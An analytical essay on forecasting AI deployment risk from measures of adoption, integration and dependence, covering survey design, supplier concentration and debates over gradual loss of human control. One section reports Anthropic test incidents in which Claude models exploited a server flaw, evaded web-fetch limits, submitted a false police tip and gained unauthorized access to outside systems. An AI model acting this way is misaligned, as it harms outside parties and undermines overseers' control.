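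The definition of AI use also limits which questions a measure can answer. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an "adopter" if it has ever paid for an AI service and as a "user" only if it pays in the period measured. A forecaster who wants to know whether firms are giving up on AI has to look at users, because a firm that stops paying still counts as an adopter.

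The two sample questions below apply these rules.

| | Adoption question | Depth question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What percentage of US businesses will report using AI in any business function in spring 2027? | Will at least 5% of all US businesses report having built new workflows for AI? |
| Fixed text | The BTOS question in use since October 19, 2026, with its examples | The answer about new workflows in the BTOS AI supplement of 2025–26 |
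| Data release | BTOS national estimates as first published, averaged over the last six surveys ending by June 30, 2027 | The first AI supplement to begin in 2027 or later, if the bureau publishes it by June 30, 2028 |
| Calculation | Yes answers divided by all answers, including "do not know" | Share of firms using AI × share of those firms reporting new workflows |
| Rule for breaks | If the text changes, average the surveys in that period that used the old text; cancel the question if there are fewer than three | A new name for AI changes nothing; cancel if the workflow answer changes or no data appear in time |
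| Level of depth | Use | Integration |
| Latest value | 25.0% | About 3% |

Averaging six surveys keeps the result from depending on which panel answers last. The supplement used for the depth question takes time to come out. The U.S. Census Bureau finished collecting the last one on February 8, 2026, and published it on May 7, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

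The depth question uses all businesses as its denominator because new adopters can distort a percentage based only on AI users. Suppose 18 of every 100 firms use AI, and 15% of those users have built new workflows. Later, 30 of every 100 use AI, and 12% of those users have built new workflows. The percentage of users with new workflows has fallen, but the number of firms with them has risen by a third, from 2.7 to 3.6 per 100.

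If the Census Bureau ever asked firms what they would lose without AI, a forecaster could raise the threshold from integration to dependence by replacing "built new workflows" with "would lose at least a fifth of output in a week."

### When the sources disagree

Sources often disagree because one records a change that another cannot detect. Averaging them loses that information. It's better to list the possible explanations for the disagreement and look for a record that would distinguish between them.

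If a company's payments for AI rise while habitual use stays flat, the most likely explanation is that the same people are using more expensive tools, particularly coding agents, or that the company is paying for unused licenses. The bill can help to separate these explanations, and Ramp now distinguishes between subscriptions, coding agents, and tokens and API charges. Rising subscription costs with no new regular users suggest unused licenses, unless the vendor raised its price. Rising token costs suggest heavier use by a few people, or automation with no human user.

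Token bills can also grow without much extra work being done. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, a news digest, relays a warning from Ramp's economist that Anthropic's business model encourages customers to use more tokens even where cheaper options would do. The forecaster should therefore leave the estimate of dependence roughly unchanged until the records show what the tokens are used for. If they are used to settle claims, the forecaster should raise the estimate sharply.

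When API use grows while surveyed adoption stays flat, existing adopters are probably automating more, which a yes-or-no question cannot measure. That is a reason to raise estimates of depth but not of the adoption rate.

Adoption may also have risen unnoticed through bought software, which a forecaster can check using the software suppliers' customer numbers. Or a few technology firms may account for all the growth, which figures for the median customer would show.

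A survey may also show no growth because it is too small to detect it. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two-thirds of Texas firms used AI in May 2026, the same as in December, while the national Census rate rose over roughly the same months. The Texas survey had 313 respondents. With a new random sample of that size each time, the margin of error on the change would be about seven points, enough to hide the national increase. The margin would be narrower if the same firms answered both times, but the result is still only weak evidence that AI use stopped growing.

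Sources can disagree about AI's effects as well as its use. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* (Makridis, Highfill and Samuels) compared industries within states and found that output since 2020 had grown more strongly where more workers reported using AI, though some of that growth came before ChatGPT existed. The BTOS rates, which the paper had only by industry, did not show the same pattern. Workers' answers may capture how much people use AI, which a firm's yes-or-no answer cannot. But the finer geographic detail in the worker data could explain the difference just as well. To test this, researchers could average the workers' answers by industry and check whether the pattern remains. If it disappears, the yes-or-no question is probably not the reason the BTOS rates failed to show it.

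## What does the gap mean for forecasts of risk from deployment?

A forecaster who confuses organizations' announcements about AI with their dependence on it will misjudge the harm AI could do. The size and direction of the error vary by risk, because different risks grow with different measures of use.

| Risk | What it grows with | Measure to forecast from | Measure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
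| Everyday errors and data leaks | Volume of use | Tasks people do with AI, including on personal accounts | Share of firms using AI |
| Disruption when a supplier fails | Dependence and shared suppliers | D(T), and the supplier's share of dependent firms | Active users |
| Job loss | Integration across functions | Processes that firms have rebuilt around AI | Employees with a chatbot |
| Loss of human control over decisions | Delegated authority and the difficulty of reversal | Decisions that take effect without approval, and the time needed to return them to people | Hours spent in AI tools |
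| Misuse by outsiders | What models can do and who can get them | Models' capabilities, availability and safeguards | Any measure of organizations' adoption |

### From measure to harm

Everyday errors are the simplest case, because their number is a product:

harmful errors = tasks × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches.

If a company's staff give AI 10,000 tasks a month, 2% of the answers (200) contain a serious error, and colleagues catch nine in ten of those, then 20 errors get through. Doubling the tasks doubles the errors if nothing else changes. But staff who have seen hundreds of good answers may check less carefully. If they catch only half of the errors, 100 get through even if the number of tasks stays at 10,000.

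Leaks of confidential data also increase with the volume of use. Personal accounts matter more for forecasting leaks than for most other forecasts, because employers can't see what staff paste into them. A company that bans chatbots may reduce its recorded use without reducing its leaks.

The Census supplement suggests that forecasts of job loss should track how many business functions use AI and how much firms spend on reorganizing, rather than how many tasks workers do with AI.

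Loss of control has two parts: how much authority an AI system has to act without asking anyone, and how hard it would be to go back. A single decision, such as a payment to a fraudster, can be hard to undo. Relying on AI to decide claims can also be hard to reverse if nobody at the firm still knows how to decide them. A firm can delegate a great deal to AI even when a person formally approves each decision. A clerk who approves 600 decisions an hour has six seconds for each. An auditor could test such approval by planting known errors among the decisions and counting how many the clerk stops.

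Misuse by outsiders needs little organizational adoption, so business surveys are the wrong starting point for forecasting it. A criminal can use a language model to write convincing fake invoices even if the victims don't use AI at all. An organization's own adoption mainly affects how vulnerable it is. A chatbot that can issue refunds gives outsiders a new system to trick, while a better fraud model makes a bank harder to defraud. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue for a broad range of defenses.

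### Two economies with the same adoption rate

Two hypothetical economies each have 1,000 firms, 40% of which use AI. In the first, 5% of the firms that use AI would have to stop work without it. In the second, 50% would. If all AI systems failed at once, 20 firms (2%) would halt in the first economy and 200 (20%) in the second. A survey that asked firms only whether they use AI would give the same result in both.

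Lightland could also turn into Deepland without any change in its adoption rate. If the share of users who can't work without AI rose from 5% to 50%, the number of firms halted would grow tenfold. If adoption instead doubled to 80% and the dependent share stayed at 5%, the number would only double.

A real outage usually affects one supplier, so the calculation needs another factor:

firms halted = all firms × adoption rate × dependent share of users × failed supplier's share of dependent firms.

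| What fails | Firms halted in Lightland | Firms halted in Deepland |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems | 20 | 200 |
| One of ten equally large suppliers | 2 | 20 |
| A supplier that serves 80% of dependent firms | 16 | 160 |

Concentration changes the pattern of losses more than their average. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. On average, two Deepland firms halt per day, whether the economy has ten equal suppliers or one. With ten, a failure happens about one day in ten and usually stops 20 firms. With one, a failure happens on average one day in 100 and stops all 200. Someone who watched the single-supplier economy for 60 days would have a 55% chance of seeing no failure, and might conclude that the arrangement was safe.

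Simultaneous failures are also harder to recover from. One insurer that loses its model can hire temporary claims handlers, but 160 firms that lose theirs on the same morning will compete for the same people. Switching suppliers is harder too. If the remaining suppliers normally handle 20% of the traffic and everyone moves to them, they face five times their usual load.

Counting suppliers can understate dependence on a single AI model, because ten software companies may all rent the same one. Many businesses have accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is only partly reassuring until a firm has tried switching between them.

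A shared model can cause harm without an outage. If most lenders in a country use the same model, and an update makes it underrate self-employed applicants, those applicants will be refused by bank after bank. Each lender's records might show only a small change in its approvals. To forecast this risk, an analyst needs to know what share of all lending decisions use the model, including decisions at lenders that could easily work without it.

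### Too early, and in the wrong place

Forecasts based on announcements tend to predict harm too early. Suppose 100 companies announce that AI runs their operations, but only ten will ever depend on it, after an average of five years. A forecaster who takes the announcements literally expects a long outage this year to halt all of them. When the outage halts almost none of them, people conclude that dependence on AI was never a serious problem, and five years later they may pay less attention to a correct warning. The forecaster would do better to estimate what share of announcements lead to dependence and how long that takes, and to revise both estimates as evidence of integration comes in.

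National averages cause the opposite error, because they hide a few deeply dependent organizations. An average dependence of 2% could mean that every firm would lose 2% of its output without AI, or that firms producing 2% of output would lose all of theirs. If those firms included the companies that process most card payments, shops that had never used AI could not take cards. Ramp's payment records already show a similar concentration in spending on AI.

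AI companies are the most important case that averages hide. AI now writes most of the code at the leading ones, and Anthropic's agents work far more hours than its employees. Yet a business survey counts each of these companies as a single user, and their use of their own models doesn't appear in card payment data.

If AI companies' own use of AI speeds up their research, more capable models could arrive sooner than a forecaster would expect from watching ordinary firms. Mistakes in AI-written code that trains or monitors models could affect every customer of the next release, and people have less time to read the code as its volume grows. Outages could also last longer if engineers normally diagnose faults with the model that has gone down, though a company can prevent this by keeping a separate copy running for them.

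These companies might not halt without AI, since their engineers could presumably still write code by hand, though more slowly. None of the companies has published the results of a drill in which it switched off its AI tools. An outsider estimating the risks of advanced AI would learn more from one such result than from another data point on the national adoption rate.

### Harm from a few autonomous uses

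Some harms require neither wide adoption nor dependence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took during tests and inside the company:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
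- using link-shortening services to evade limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

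Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The cases are therefore evidence of how harm can arise, but weak evidence that it will be large. In each case, a model could act on an outside system, so a company with ten agents that can do this may carry more of this risk than one with 10,000 employees who use a chatbot for drafting.

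An earlier and more serious set of incidents shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

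Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four incidents, which makes the rate one incident per 120 million transcripts. But the relevant transcripts are those in which the model had a chance to reach an outside system. Three of the four incidents came from about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have gotten online. The rate in that set was one incident per 47,000 transcripts, about 2,500 times higher.

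Neither rate applies to an ordinary business, because cybersecurity tests ask a model to break into computer systems, and these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. The comparison still suggests that forecasts would be better if they counted only sessions in which an AI system can change something in the outside world.

Such incidents are also easy to miss. Anthropic's first search overlooked some transcripts from tests with internet access, and the company didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. A firm that keeps no transcripts of its agents' work might never learn of a similar incident, so a lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence of safety.

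### Does slow diffusion leave time to adapt?

If organizations take decades to rebuild their work around AI, most of the risks in the table will grow slowly, and governments and firms can respond as they learn. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to transform economies.

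Their argument rests on three premises:

- AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so a more capable model changes little by itself.
- A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organizations and laws have to change around it. Each step has its own speed limit.
- Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so an AI that improves its own design can't remove them.

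*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay by the same two writers, adds evidence on how deeply people use AI. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. A forecast of medical errors based on the share of doctors who used AI for any purpose would have greatly overestimated how many diagnoses involved a chatbot.

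The same essay contains a counterexample. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to use a reasoning model, and use of these models rose dramatically without people having to learn anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly answer that this changed a product, not an organization. But if a firm already sends its claims through a supplier's software, the supplier could change a default and the firm could come to rely on a new model without deciding to.

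A more serious reply is that an argument about the whole economy doesn't cover the organizations where AI spreads fastest. AI companies are the first to use their own products, and they have the skills to integrate them. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in their guide, where they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) limits the framework to a world without such a break from past patterns, and says that software engineers and AI researchers are the first to face the question of how to adapt. The slow-diffusion argument is therefore most persuasive for risks that depend on many organizations changing, such as widespread job loss, and least persuasive for those that depend on only a few.

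The guide also treats the economic and safety arguments as largely separate. A reader can accept that diffusion is slow and still doubt that people will stay in control while it happens.

### Can control erode gradually?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop that doubt into an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by arguing that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to educate and listen to them, and a company that needs skilled staff has to offer what they want.

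AI could weaken this second source of influence. If it becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more work, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. As human labor becomes less important, strikes, wages and workers' spending will matter less too. Companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to influence politics, so a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. None of this requires a sudden jump in capabilities or an AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be permanent and even lead to human extinction.

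The argument assumes that AI will replace people rather than assist them, that firms that keep people in charge will lose to competitors, and that nobody will reverse the process in time. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, challenge the first assumption. They argue that AI can develop in different directions, including ones that make teams of people and models more capable together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the third, and objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

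The best reply is that an organization can delegate a decision and still control it, as long as someone has the authority, knowledge and practical means to take it back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work. If they are right, human participation will change form but continue. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labor may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Much therefore depends on whether close oversight costs a firm so much that competitors can drive it out of business, which nobody has measured.

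Part of the process can begin before firms use AI much. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and workers will stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Hosseini and Lichtinger's job data fit this prediction, since junior employment fell before most adopters had advertised for someone to integrate AI. Other explanations fit too, including the end of a boom in tech hiring. But if expectations alone can leave a firm with fewer people who can do the work without AI, measures of AI use won't detect the loss, and forecasters have to count those people instead.

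### What would count for each side

The two arguments agree on more than their titles suggest. People could lose influence slowly, so evidence that AI is spreading slowly doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues. Evidence that it is spreading quickly would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about timing, but people could still be in charge. Adoption rates provide almost no evidence about whether people stay in charge.

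| Measure | Result that would favor Narayanan and Kapoor | Result that would favor Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time from buying AI to using it for most cases in a core process | Stays at several years for each new group of buyers | None, since their argument works at any speed |
| Decisions that take effect without approval | Increase mainly where mistakes are cheap to undo | Increase in hiring, lending and investment as well |
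| Planted errors that human reviewers catch | Most, even as volume grows | Fewer each year |
| Time needed to return a process to people | Stays short because firms rehearse | Grows as trained staff leave |
| Firms that keep close human oversight | Hold their market share | Lose business to firms that don't |

Labor's share of national income would be another test, though a slow one. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, and they expect it to fall toward zero if AI replaces human work. In one scenario they describe, the economy thrives while people's share of economic influence shrinks, so strong economic growth would not be reassuring.

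The few depth measures available in 2026, such as the Census figures on new workflows and the Bank of England's on autonomous agents, suggest that most firms are changing slowly. Software and AI companies are moving much faster. There is hardly any evidence from either group on the lower rows of the table, which matter most for control.

### Do agents shorten the path to dependence?

An agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out a task over many steps. Agents could speed up integration because they can write the code that connects a model to a company's other systems, which firms used to hire programmers to do. They can also use software through the same screens employees use, so a firm may not need to rebuild anything.

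A firm that has connected the system becomes dependent on it only once the firm has tested and approved the new process and its ability to work the old way has declined. The table gives invented but plausible times for these steps at an insurer that loses a fifth of its claims handlers each year and replaces none of them.

| Step | Months without agents | Months with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the AI to the claims system | 6 | 1 |
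| Test it and approve its use | 6 | 6 |
| Lose half of the trained handlers through ordinary departures | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 49 | 44 |

In this example, agents shorten the path by only about a tenth. If the insurer dismisses half its handlers as soon as it approves the system, the time falls from 12 months to seven. Agents therefore make the most difference at firms that cut staff quickly, and a forecaster should follow staffing decisions as closely as sales of agents.

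Evidence from 2026 shows that companies can delegate more work soon after they get agents. In Anthropic's data, people delegated more in Claude Code than in the company's other apps, even for the same kind of work. But rapid growth in use can stop quickly. Uber imposed a cap on Claude Code, which would have been much harder if its engineers had been unable to work without it.

Firms probably also come to depend on AI faster when they can easily check its results. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. Yet AI does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, where people can direct it and check each result. A forecaster might therefore expect firms to depend on agents first in programming, where automated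 tests catch many mistakes, and later in work such as negotiating contracts, where a bad result may take years to appear.

A company can give an AI agent authority long before it depends on the agent. On the day it buys the agent, it can hand over passwords, a payment card and access to customer records, while its staff can still do all the work themselves. The risk of harmful actions then rises immediately, but the risk from a supplier's failure rises only as staff leave or forget how to do the work. A forecast that uses one date for "adoption" will be wrong about when at least one of these risks rises.

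Agents may also make it easier for a firm to recover when a supplier's model fails. An agent's ability to connect one supplier's model to a claims system should help it connect a second supplier's, which would reduce the harm from a single failure. This would not help if all the suppliers went down, or if the agent itself ran on the failed model.

New companies can skip the slowest step in the table. An insurer founded in 2026 with five employees and several AI agents has no former claims handlers to recall and no manual procedure to revive. It could depend completely on AI from its first day, but it would count as only one small firm in the adoption rate.
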